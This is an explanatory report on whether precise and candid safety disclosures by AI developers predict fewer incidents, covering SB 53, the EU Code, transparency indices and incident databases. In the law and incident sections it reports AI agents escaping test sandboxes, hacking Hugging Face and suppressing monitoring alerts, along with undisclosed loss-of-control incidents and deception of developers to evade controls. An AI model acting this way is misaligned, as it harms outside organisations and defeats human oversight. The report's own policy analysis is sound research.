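# Do precise and candid answers from AI developers predict safer outcomes?

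## What is being asked, and where developers give their answers

Artificial intelligence developers describe the risks of their systems in policies on handling dangerous models, technical documents released with each new model, reports to regulators and, in some cases, answers to questionnaires from outside groups. These answers vary widely in precision and candor. One developer names the test it runs, the score that would stop a release and the executive who decides, while another says only that it takes safety seriously. Only some developers describe their own failures.

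Do developers that give precise and candid answers go on to have fewer or less serious incidents than other developers? Precision is the extent to which an answer names things that someone could check, such as thresholds, dates, responsible people and test results. Much of the literature calls this specificity. Candour is willingness to state unfavourable facts about oneself, including failures, gaps and things one does not know. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, where stated, nearly did.

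Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether precise and candid answers from AI developers predict safer outcomes. Researchers have studied similar questions in finance, medicine and industrial regulation, but their findings may not carry over to AI. As of late 2026, there is also a record of what AI developers wrote and what their systems did next, though it covers only a handful of companies over a few years.

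### Why outsiders rely on documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety policies of 12 developers and describes who might use such scores. Regulators want to know whether a policy meets the law, and investors want to estimate their exposure to AI risks. Companies that build products on someone else's model may inherit its faults and the liability for them.

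Almost none of these readers can watch a safety team at work. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of their study, that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. Lawmakers have the same difficulty. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with its main AI safety law and must wait for press reports, whistleblowers or the Attorney General's suspicions.

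If precise answers predict safer conduct, reading a developer's documents can partly replace inspection and takes less effort. Otherwise, a buyer who picks the vendor with the most detailed policy may only be rewarding good writing.

### Four places where answers appear

A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy for judging and handling severe risks from its models. Other names for it include "preparedness framework" and "responsible scaling policy". The developer typically describes which capabilities would worry it (such as helping to make biological weapons), how it will test for them and what protections it will add if a model has them. Some developers also say when they would pause.

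A **model card**, also called a system card, comes out with a particular model and reports the model's tests, limits and safeguards. It mostly covers what the developer did, so readers can compare it with the developer's framework, which mostly covers what the developer will do.

**Regulatory filings.** These include reports that the law requires and replies to a regulator's questions. Much of this material is confidential.

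In a questionnaire, an outsider picks the questions, which makes it easier to notice when a developer avoids one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, included a 34-question company survey in its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*: 16 questions on whistleblowing policies, six on external testing before release, three on the use of models inside the company, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, the G7 countries' effort to agree on conduct for advanced AI developers. Participants answer a common set of questions, and the OECD publishes the answers.

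A company's failure to answer is also informative, though hard to interpret. Five of nine companies completed the survey for the July 2026 edition of the index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and they have the four lowest overall scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Careless companies might be ignoring surveys, but the reviewers also used survey responses as evidence, so a company that didn't respond gave them less to credit. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends the index as a benchmark of vendors' governance, while noting that the grades are averages of expert judgement and are not backed by an independent audit.

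### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires such a company to publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, which can appear in a model card. It must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from using its models internally, and these summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic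 risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including risk thresholds, mitigations and the use of outside assessors. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each one, so two companies could both comply, one with numbers and named officers and the other with a paragraph of general intentions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, includes the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes as it implements the law.

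The law may soon change. In November 2026 a state report proposed that California, rather than companies, set baseline standards and that independent testing be mandatory, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are recommendations so far. Newsom had already signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a state-recognised system of AI auditors and verification organisations. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) compares this system to those of Connecticut and Virginia. New York and Illinois now have their own laws on frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

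In the European Union, the AI Act sets developers' duties and a Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. Developers may choose another way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code meant for the most advanced models. That part has stricter requirements for the contents of a framework than the Californian law does. Signatories must define and justify tiers of risk, estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, and explain who is responsible for what. For each model, they must also report on their safety mitigations, including "their limitations", which makes some candour compulsory.

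Developers send the EU's AI Office the full model report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The most precise and candid answers in Europe could therefore be in reports that independent researchers can't read, and a study of public documents would miss them.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. In October the European Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. California had no similar opportunity to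 act on OpenAI's breach of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, which the state said fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

### Precision, candour, strictness and accuracy

People often confuse several qualities when they call a safety policy "good". Suppose a developer writes, "We test our models for hacking ability before release and act on what we find." Here are four ways to rewrite that sentence.

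| Rewritten commitment | Precise? | Candid? | Strict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Before each release our security team runs 40 hacking tasks. If the model completes more than 38, the head of security writes a memo within 60 days." | Yes | No | No |
| "We test for hacking ability, but we have sometimes released a model before the tests were finished, and we don't know how much they miss." | No | Yes | No |
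| "We will never release a model that could give real help to a criminal hacker." | No | No | Yes |
| "Before each release an outside laboratory runs 40 hacking tasks, and we hold back any model that completes more than 10." | Yes | No | Yes |

Strictness is how much a commitment requires of the company. The memo promise is easy to check but requires almost nothing. The "never release" promise requires a great deal, but "real help" is so vague that nobody could show the company had broken it.

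The table has no column for accuracy because a reader cannot judge it from the wording. If the developer in the last row had never hired a laboratory, its sentence would still earn the same marks for precision and strictness. Precision does make the claim easier to check, because someone can ask which laboratory ran the tests and when. A vague statement often contains nothing definite enough to be false, so a ban on false statements, like California's, is less likely to apply to it.

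Stelling and colleagues found that most developers' frameworks use vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that thresholds often depend on words like "severe" that have no measurable definition. Scoring systems do not always separate precision from strictness, so a high score can reflect either.

### Dangers and safeguards

It also matters what an answer is precise about. It may describe a danger, as in "The model completed 31 of our 40 hacking tasks," or safeguards, as in "A filter checks every request, it stopped 97% of attacks in our tests, and the head of security can shut the service down."

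Exact detail about dangerous abilities and exact detail about safeguards could well predict opposite outcomes. A developer that reports a lot of detail about dangerous abilities may simply have a more dangerous model, and more incidents to come. It may also have looked harder for those abilities than its rivals did. Detail about safeguards ought to go with fewer incidents, provided that the safeguards exist and work. The Californian law and the EU Code both call for information on both subjects, so one document will usually contain both. If a researcher combines them into a single precision score, the two relationships can cancel out, and the score will seem unrelated to outcomes.

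### Predicting and causing

If developers with precise documents turned out to have fewer incidents, there would be at least three possible explanations. Writing a precise policy might make a company safer, for instance because staff then know who has to stop a release. Something else, such as a large and experienced safety team, might produce both the precise policy and the good record. Or the good record might come first, because a company that has had few incidents may find it easier to be open. To rule out this last explanation, a researcher has to use documents written before the incidents.

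A buyer choosing between vendors only needs precise documents to predict safety. If they are a reliable sign of a good safety team, the buyer does not need them to have created that team. A regulator who plans to make every developer write precisely needs the writing to cause safer conduct or bring some other benefit, such as promises the regulator can enforce. Otherwise, companies without a good safety team will learn to write like those with one, their conduct will not change, and buyers will lose a useful sign.

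Exposure complicates both uses, because the more people use a developer's systems, the more chances there are for an incident. A careful developer with many users can have more incidents than a careless one with few.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Scores for documents and counts of incidents come in different units, so a natural first step is to compare only the order in which they put the developers. Rank correlation does this with a number from -1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, -1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means that knowing one order is little help in guessing the other. The usual version, Spearman's, takes the difference *d* between each developer's two ranks and, for *n* developers without ties, computes

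1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

As an example, the table compares the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for safety frameworks and current harms across five companies whose grades do not tie. A higher grade is better.

| Developer | Safety frameworks | Rank | Current harms | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 1 | B- | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2 | C | 2 | 0 |
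| Meta | C- | 3 | D- | 4 | 1 |
| xAI | D | 4 | F | 5 | 1 |
| Z.ai | D- | 5 | C- | 3 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. For all nine companies it is 0.74, with tied companies given the average of the places they share.

This is weak evidence that better frameworks predict safer outcomes. The same seven reviewers gave both sets of grades, and a reviewer who thinks well of a company may mark it up on both. The grade for current harms is also a judgement, not a count of incidents. (If companies were ranked from most incidents to fewest, a link between good documents and safety would appear as a negative correlation.) The comparison also covers only five companies. Of the 120 ways to order them, 14 agree with the framework ranking at least as well as this one does, so chance alone would produce a result this strong about 12% of the time.

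## How the precision and candour of answers are scored

Three groups have published scores for what AI developers disclose or promise about their models. One counts how many of 100 facts a company has made public, another marks safety frameworks against 65 criteria, and the third collects many kinds of evidence and asks experts to assign letter grades. None of them scores candour or precision separately.

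| | Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | SaferAI's study of safety frameworks | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What scorers read | Company reports and public documents | Safety frameworks only | Public documents, news, test results, survey answers |
| Companies | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Items | 100 | 65 | 37 |
| Scale | 0 or 1 for each item | 0% to 100% for each item | One letter for each group of items |
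| If scorers disagree | They discuss it and agree on a score | They revise until few disagreements remain | Staff average the grades |
| Highest | IBM, 95 | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) |
| Middle | Mean of 41 | Median of 18% | Median of 0.88, a D- |
| Lowest | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F (0.33) |

### Counting disclosed facts

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 concern what happens after release. Seven companies wrote reports answering the questions, and the researchers compiled reports for six others from public documents.

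One question is whether a company has published its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything, for at least one channel through which it offers the model. Anthropic did not send in a report, so the researchers searched for the answer themselves, and two of them independently marked it yes or no. Anthropic earned all four points in the group that includes this question, so the answer must have been yes, which accounts for one of its 46 total points. Mistral earned none of the four.

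A company can earn the point by publishing its prompts for a single channel, and there are no half points, so the point does not show how much the company published. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has posted the prompts for its website and mobile apps since August 2024, but not for the interface that software developers use. The programmer Simon Willison found that the published text leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools.

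The two scorers disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 answers, or about 11%, and settled each case by discussion. Companies then saw their draft scores and could dispute them or publish more information.

The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two are not directly comparable because the researchers kept only nine of the old questions unchanged. Precision now counts for more, since some of the old questions rewarded vague answers. A company could once earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but it must now list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

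A company still earns the same point for disclosing a lax risk threshold as for disclosing a strict one. Seven companies earned that point. Much of the total score also has little to do with safety. Nine questions cover computing power, including the water used in training, and only five are listed under risks.

A few of the questions come close to measuring candour, and companies did badly on them. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published tests of the models' risks at release, and only three reported how well their safeguards work. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, information that would help readers judge whether a good result is meaningful. A researcher interested in candour could learn more from these answers than from the total score.

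### Marking the wording of safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They excluded model cards and research papers, partly because large companies publish more of them and would have had an advantage. They drew their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they call the resulting benchmark aspirational, which helps explain why the best company scored only 34%.

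One criterion is how often a company says it will test its models for dangerous abilities. A researcher finds the relevant passage, compares it with a checklist and picks one of seven scores: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. Naver, a South Korean internet company, received 90% for committing to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Anthropic received 100% for specifying both a time interval and an increase in computing power. Seven of the 12 companies received 10% or less.

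Two other researchers then check all the scores for consistency. The team publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so outsiders can see where they disagree. The team weights the criteria by importance within each of four areas, then averages the four area scores to get an overall score. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, giving an overall score of 34%. These scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

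An answer that says "we will" scores higher than one that says "we may", even if the rest of the sentence is the same. That makes sense for judging commitments, because a company that says "may" has not committed itself to anything. But it means the score reflects both how precise an answer is and how strict a commitment it makes.

The researchers say they score the presence of commitments, not their quality, and they take the documents at face value. A company could score well for defining a threshold for dangerous abilities even if the threshold is too high to catch them before release. The scale is a little misleading because its description of a 75% score includes the words "Implementation appears thorough", although the scorers saw only the policy. A safer reading would be "the description appears thorough".

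### Asking experts for grades

For the AI Safety Index, staff at the Future of Life Institute gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read it and grade each company, though not every expert grades every area. The experts decide for themselves how much each indicator matters.

For example, on the indicator for reporting serious incidents to governments, the evidence sheet describes Anthropic's written procedure for identifying incidents, assembling a response team and meeting legal reporting deadlines. For OpenAI, the sheet cites the company's survey answer that no written policy requires it to notify any outside body, and lists nine public reports on malicious uses of the company's systems. The staff found no information for xAI.

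The experts read the evidence on incident reporting alongside nine other indicators and give one grade for information sharing. Anthropic's average was B+, OpenAI's B- and xAI's D. Nobody outside the panel can tell how much the incident-reporting evidence contributed. OpenAI candidly admitted in its survey answer that it had no policy. One expert might have given credit for the admission while another took marks off for the missing policy, and the published grade would not show these separate judgements.

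The institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. They clearly disagreed on governance, for example, where some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there.

When experts grade information sharing, they also consider whether a company has signed voluntary commitments, how it lobbies on safety laws and whether its leaders speak publicly about extreme risks. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice.

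### Counting names, numbers and hedges

Scoring documents by reading them takes a lot of work. Stelling and colleagues reviewed just over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions. Software can produce a cruder score almost instantly, and finance researchers have used it to score company reports.

A common way to score precision is to have a program calculate the share of a text's words that are named entities (such as particular people, organisations, places or products) or numbers, dates and amounts. A higher share suggests a more precise document. A second measure is the share of words that appear on a list of hedging words, such as "may", "could" and "appropriate", and a higher share of these suggests a vaguer document.

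This is easy to try by hand on two phrases about protecting models from theft, both of which Stelling and colleagues discuss. In its framework, Amazon names an encryption method, a US government security standard and a product ("AES-256 GCM and FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certified AWS Key Management Service"). xAI writes in its framework that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". The count below treats technical standards as names.

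| Phrase | Words | Words in names or numbers | Hedging words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 10 (83%) | 0 (0%) |
| xAI | 5 | 0 (0%) | 1 (20%) |

The human scorers reached a similar verdict. They gave Amazon 74% for its security measures and xAI 0%.

The method can give precise statements low scores. Stelling and colleagues suggest "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" as an example of a measurable safeguard, where a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. One of the six words is a number, so the phrase scores 17%, far below Amazon's, even though it sets a clear pass mark. The method also doesn't account for negation, so "We have now adopted FIPS 140-2 Level 3" and "We have not adopted FIPS 140-2 Level 3" both score 50%.

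Counting hedges can lower the score of a candid answer. "Our tests may miss some dangerous abilities" admits a limitation that readers would want to know about, but the program counts "may" as a sign of vagueness, so a company could improve its score by deleting the sentence.

An AI model that reads for meaning might do better. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for information on the six companies that had not submitted reports. For the average company, it found more information than the human team on 13 questions and less on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts still had to check everything.

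### Whether the scores agree

If the Transparency Index and the information-sharing grades both measure openness, they should rank companies similarly. Eight companies have both scores. As before, tied companies get an average rank.

| Developer | Transparency Index | Rank | Information sharing, July 2026 | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | B+ | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | B- | 2.5 | 0.25 |
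| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | B- | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | D- | 7.5 | 12.25 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | D+ | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | D | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | D- | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | D | 5.5 | 6.25 |

(Wan and colleagues print two different totals for both Anthropic and Meta. The ones here fit the published mean, as does the 18 for Mistral, and the order is the same either way.)

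The last column adds up to 20.5, which gives a rank correlation of 0.76, or 0.75 after adjusting for ties. Agreement this strong would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

However, nearly all of the agreement comes from both scores ranking Anthropic, Google and OpenAI above the other five companies. Among those five, the rank correlation is -0.05, so knowing one order doesn't help in guessing the other. The two scores therefore can't reliably show whether, say, DeepSeek is more open than xAI.

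Those two companies account for most of the disagreement. DeepSeek lets anyone download its model and describes how it built the model, so it scored three of the four points for basic model information and four of the nine for computing power. The information-sharing grade has no indicators for either subject. Its indicators include publishing a system prompt, publishing a specification of the model's intended behaviour, reporting to the G7 process and answering the institute's survey, none of which DeepSeek had done.

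xAI is the reverse case. It earned no points in the Transparency Index for its data sources, its risk disclosures or the safeguards it trains into its models. But the Future of Life Institute could credit it with publishing system prompts, signing the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and having a chief executive, Elon Musk, who warns that AI could kill everyone.

Timing does not seem to explain the difference. The Future of Life Institute also published grades in December 2025, the same month as the Transparency Index. For the seven companies with both scores that month, the rank correlation is lower, at 0.63. xAI had a C then, the same grade as Google. Without xAI, the correlation rises to 0.89.

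Six companies appear in both SaferAI's study and the Transparency Index, and the rank correlation between their overall scores is 0.54. For the five companies that have both a SaferAI score and a July 2026 grade from the Future of Life Institute for their published safety frameworks, the rank correlation is 0.9. The second correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence.

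With so few companies, one unusual case can change any of these figures a lot. Anyone who finds that a score predicts incidents should check whether another score does too, and whether the result holds without the three leaders.

### Writing to the rubric

Companies that know the criteria can write their documents to match them, as has already happened with the Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues report that for the 2024 edition, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 questions, which accounted for much of the rise in the mean score from 37 to 58. In 2025, the average score rose by 9.7 points after companies saw their draft scores and replied. AI21 Labs gained 19 points, more than xAI's entire score. The researchers conclude that a company's score depends considerably on the effort it puts in.

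An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their models from theft, despite promising the US government that they would. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index had disclosed their measures, some of them because of the index. For an index of transparency, this is mostly a success, because the public learns more. But a company can describe its security measures without improving them, so a higher score on this question is weak evidence of better security. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people target it.

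The scorers tell companies how to raise their scores. The Future of Life Institute lists changes each company could make with "relatively modest effort", such as replacing qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. SaferAI offers a suggestion with each of its 780 scores. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best commitment any developer has made on each criterion. They say that closing this gap could make companies substantially safer, "Assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", an assumption that nobody has yet tested.

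SaferAI discloses that it also helped write one of the frameworks it scored. The framework belongs to G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The help may have improved G42's risk management or only the document, and the score would be the same either way.

Some kinds of precision are harder to fake than others. If xAI replaced its phrase about "appropriate" standards with Amazon's list, its share of names and numbers would rise from 0% to 83% without any change to its security, but a customer or auditor could find out if the claim were false. A promise to run tests every three months is easier to fake, since nobody can show that the company has broken it until three months have passed.

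Scorers can change their questions to make it harder for companies to prepare, as the Transparency Index did in 2025, but they can't then compare one year with the next. The AI Safety Index kept all 35 of its previous indicators in July 2026 and added two, which makes trends easier to follow but also helps companies prepare. Companies can also stop cooperating. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the Transparency Index, reports in its summary *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

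The best test of whether precise documents predict fewer incidents would use documents that companies wrote before they had seen any scoring criteria. Few such documents are left. SaferAI released its first ratings in 2024, so even the frameworks in its later study may reflect what companies learned from those ratings.

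## How AI incidents are counted, and what the counts miss

A researcher who wants to test whether developers' answers predict safety also needs a measure of what went wrong, such as the number of incidents attributed to each developer. Public databases record these incidents, but most of their entries begin as news stories. An event is therefore usually counted only if someone notices it, connects it to an AI system and writes about it.

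### From event to entry

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone. An editor checks whether each report describes an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment that involved an AI system. If it does, the editor creates a numbered incident or adds the report to an existing one, so ten news stories about one robotaxi crash count as one incident. The editor also lists the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system and the people harmed. Editors don't require proof, so many incident titles contain the word "reportedly".

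Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reports that editors added 148 of those entries in the previous three months, and warns against treating clusters among them as measures of how often harm occurs. One of the 148 is a wrongful arrest in Maryland that dates from June 2021. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some election fakes there and then searched the local press for earlier cases.

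Most entries also have little to do with the dangers that safety frameworks cover. In Atherton's grouping, 76 of the 148 fall under scams and impersonation, political influence, sexual imagery or other misuse of synthetic media, and only 11 fall under AI agents and cybersecurity. A good policy on biological weapons could do nothing to prevent voice-cloning scams, so a fair test has to compare a document with the kinds of incident it is meant to prevent.

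The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the same entries. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that a language model reads the reports, sorts each incident by type of risk and rates the harm. A trend that appears in both the database and the tracker is only one piece of evidence, because both rely on the same reports.

The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to collect news articles and group those about the same event. The software also separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly have led to harm. The monitor depends less on what a few editors choose to research, but it still misses events that no news outlet covers.

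| | AI Incident Database | MIT AI Incident Tracker | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public reports, mostly news, that people submit or editors find | The AI Incident Database | News articles that software collects |
| What gets in | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Whatever the database includes | Harm linked to an AI system, with hazards listed separately |
| Developer | Editors name the alleged developer | Taken from the database | Depends on what the articles report |
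| Severity | No single scale for every entry | A language model rates ten types of harm | Software labels the harm |

### Working out whose system it was

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* lists the developer as unknown in almost half of its incidents since 2015. Among the ten most frequently reported developers, OpenAI (14%) and Meta (10%) had the most incidents.

Incidents without a known developer are unlikely to be a random sample. Someone who chats with ChatGPT knows which product they are using, and there is usually a transcript. When scammers cloned a daughter's voice in May 2026 to defraud her mother in the San Francisco Bay Area, the mother could not tell which company's software they had used. A developer whose tools are popular with scammers could therefore have a short incident record, especially if people can download its models and run them privately.

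Even when the developer is known, its share of the blame may be small because a person also did something wrong or careless, as in two entries from the same three months. In one, somebody used a ChatGPT-generated image of a nonexistent homeless man in false reports of burglary and sexual battery. In the other, invented legal quotations that Anthropic's Claude reportedly produced ended up in a court filing.

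OpenAI or its products appear in at least 11 titles in Atherton's list, and Claude appears in at least one, but ChatGPT has far more users than Claude. MIT found that incidents associated with OpenAI rose sharply in 2023, after the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. Wider use could explain much of that rise.

### Judging how serious an incident was

The count gives every incident equal weight, however serious the harm. The 148 new entries include both an AI announcer that skipped graduates' names at a college in Arizona and a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke.

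Weighting incidents by severity would help if people agreed on severity. MIT asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to rate ten incidents independently, each on ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random scoring would produce. (The measure, quadratic weighted kappa, squares the gap between two ratings, so a disagreement of three steps counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one.)

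The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on joint ratings. Several language models agreed with the joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers' first ratings had agreed with each other. That is a fairly easy test, since the joint ratings should contain fewer errors than either reviewer's first ratings. MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its answers 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%.

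The pilot had only ten incidents and two reviewers, so it can't show exactly how unreliable severity ratings are. But many developers have only a few recorded incidents, and changing a single rating could reverse the ranking of two developers.

### Why a longer record can mean a safer company

The number of incidents in a developer's record depends on four things:

recorded incidents = exposure × true rate × chance of detection × chance of publication

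Exposure is how much people use the developer's systems, and the true rate is how often that use leads to an incident. Detection means someone finds out about the incident, and publication means it reaches the public record. Suppose two developers differ only in how well they look for incidents and how willing they are to publish them.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks handled | 10 million | 10 million |
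| True incidents, at 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Found | 90 (90%) | 30 (30%) |
| Published, and so recorded | 81 (90% of those found) | 9 (30% of those found) |

Developers A and B are equally safe, but A's record makes it look nine times as dangerous. B would need 900 actual incidents to have as many recorded incidents as A. Even if A halved its actual incident rate, it would still have about 40 recorded incidents, compared with B's nine.

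Dividing each count by exposure corrects for one developer having more users, but exposure is equal here, so the comparison doesn't change. Collecting more data wouldn't solve the problem either. Candour itself raises the count, because a candid developer might publish 90% of the incidents it finds. A researcher could find that candid developers have more recorded incidents and wrongly conclude that candour is associated with less safe outcomes. Precision could also be associated with higher counts if the developers that describe their monitoring most exactly also monitor best, and therefore find more incidents.

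The formula leaves out severity, although severe incidents are probably easier to detect than minor ones. It also leaves out whether anyone identifies the developer, which affects the count for each developer.

The chance that an incident is published usually can't be observed, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI allows an estimate. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right and cover the same kinds of event, OpenAI had published at most about a third. A developer that had lost control 27 times and published every case would have the same public count.

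We don't know how likely OpenAI is to detect an incident. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to OpenAI's claim that it didn't know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it days later. If OpenAI missed an incident that large, it could also have missed smaller ones, and the true number of incidents could be well above 80.

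Other developers' silence is even harder to interpret. When OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that Meta, Google DeepMind and others could have had similar incidents without disclosing them. Soon afterwards, Meta reported an escape of its own, which a count made a few days earlier would have missed.

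### Why companies avoid recording harm

Companies know the most about their own systems' failures, but they have a strong reason not to write them down. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, traces this to tort law, which lets people sue for damages if they can establish a harm. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped that companies would contribute their own data. But in a lawsuit, a plaintiff's lawyer would want to obtain any detailed internal account of what went wrong and why.

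McGregor thinks the legal risk to companies is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. That case was not about AI models, but he sees courts becoming more willing to treat software as a product that can be defective.

Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and reports of flaws in models. These can help engineers fix the same problems without anyone describing them as "harm". They also make it harder to compare companies, because one may file an event as an incident and another as a bug.

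McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. A company that followed this advice could become safer while its public record stayed almost empty. The advice makes sense for the company, but it would further weaken the relationship between public records and safety.

Hiding incidents has legal risks too. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices, and the gap between 80 incidents and 27 helps its case. But the state also uses OpenAI's openness against it by citing the company's own report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that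 every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem. Lawyers at other companies could take the case as a reason to disclose more or to write less down.

Aviation encourages people to report failures by treating a first failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish. McGregor wants the same for AI. He suggests that governments begin with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing information about software vulnerabilities and because companies are less likely to resist. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting.

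### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reporting could raise the chance of publication for every developer, but the current laws cover few events. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The text in AGORA defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

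- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

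At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services gave the state's judgement that OpenAI's July 2026 incident fell below the threshold, Pho reported for Mission Local. The first three categories didn't apply because nobody reported a death or injury, and the law reserves "catastrophic" for risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis.

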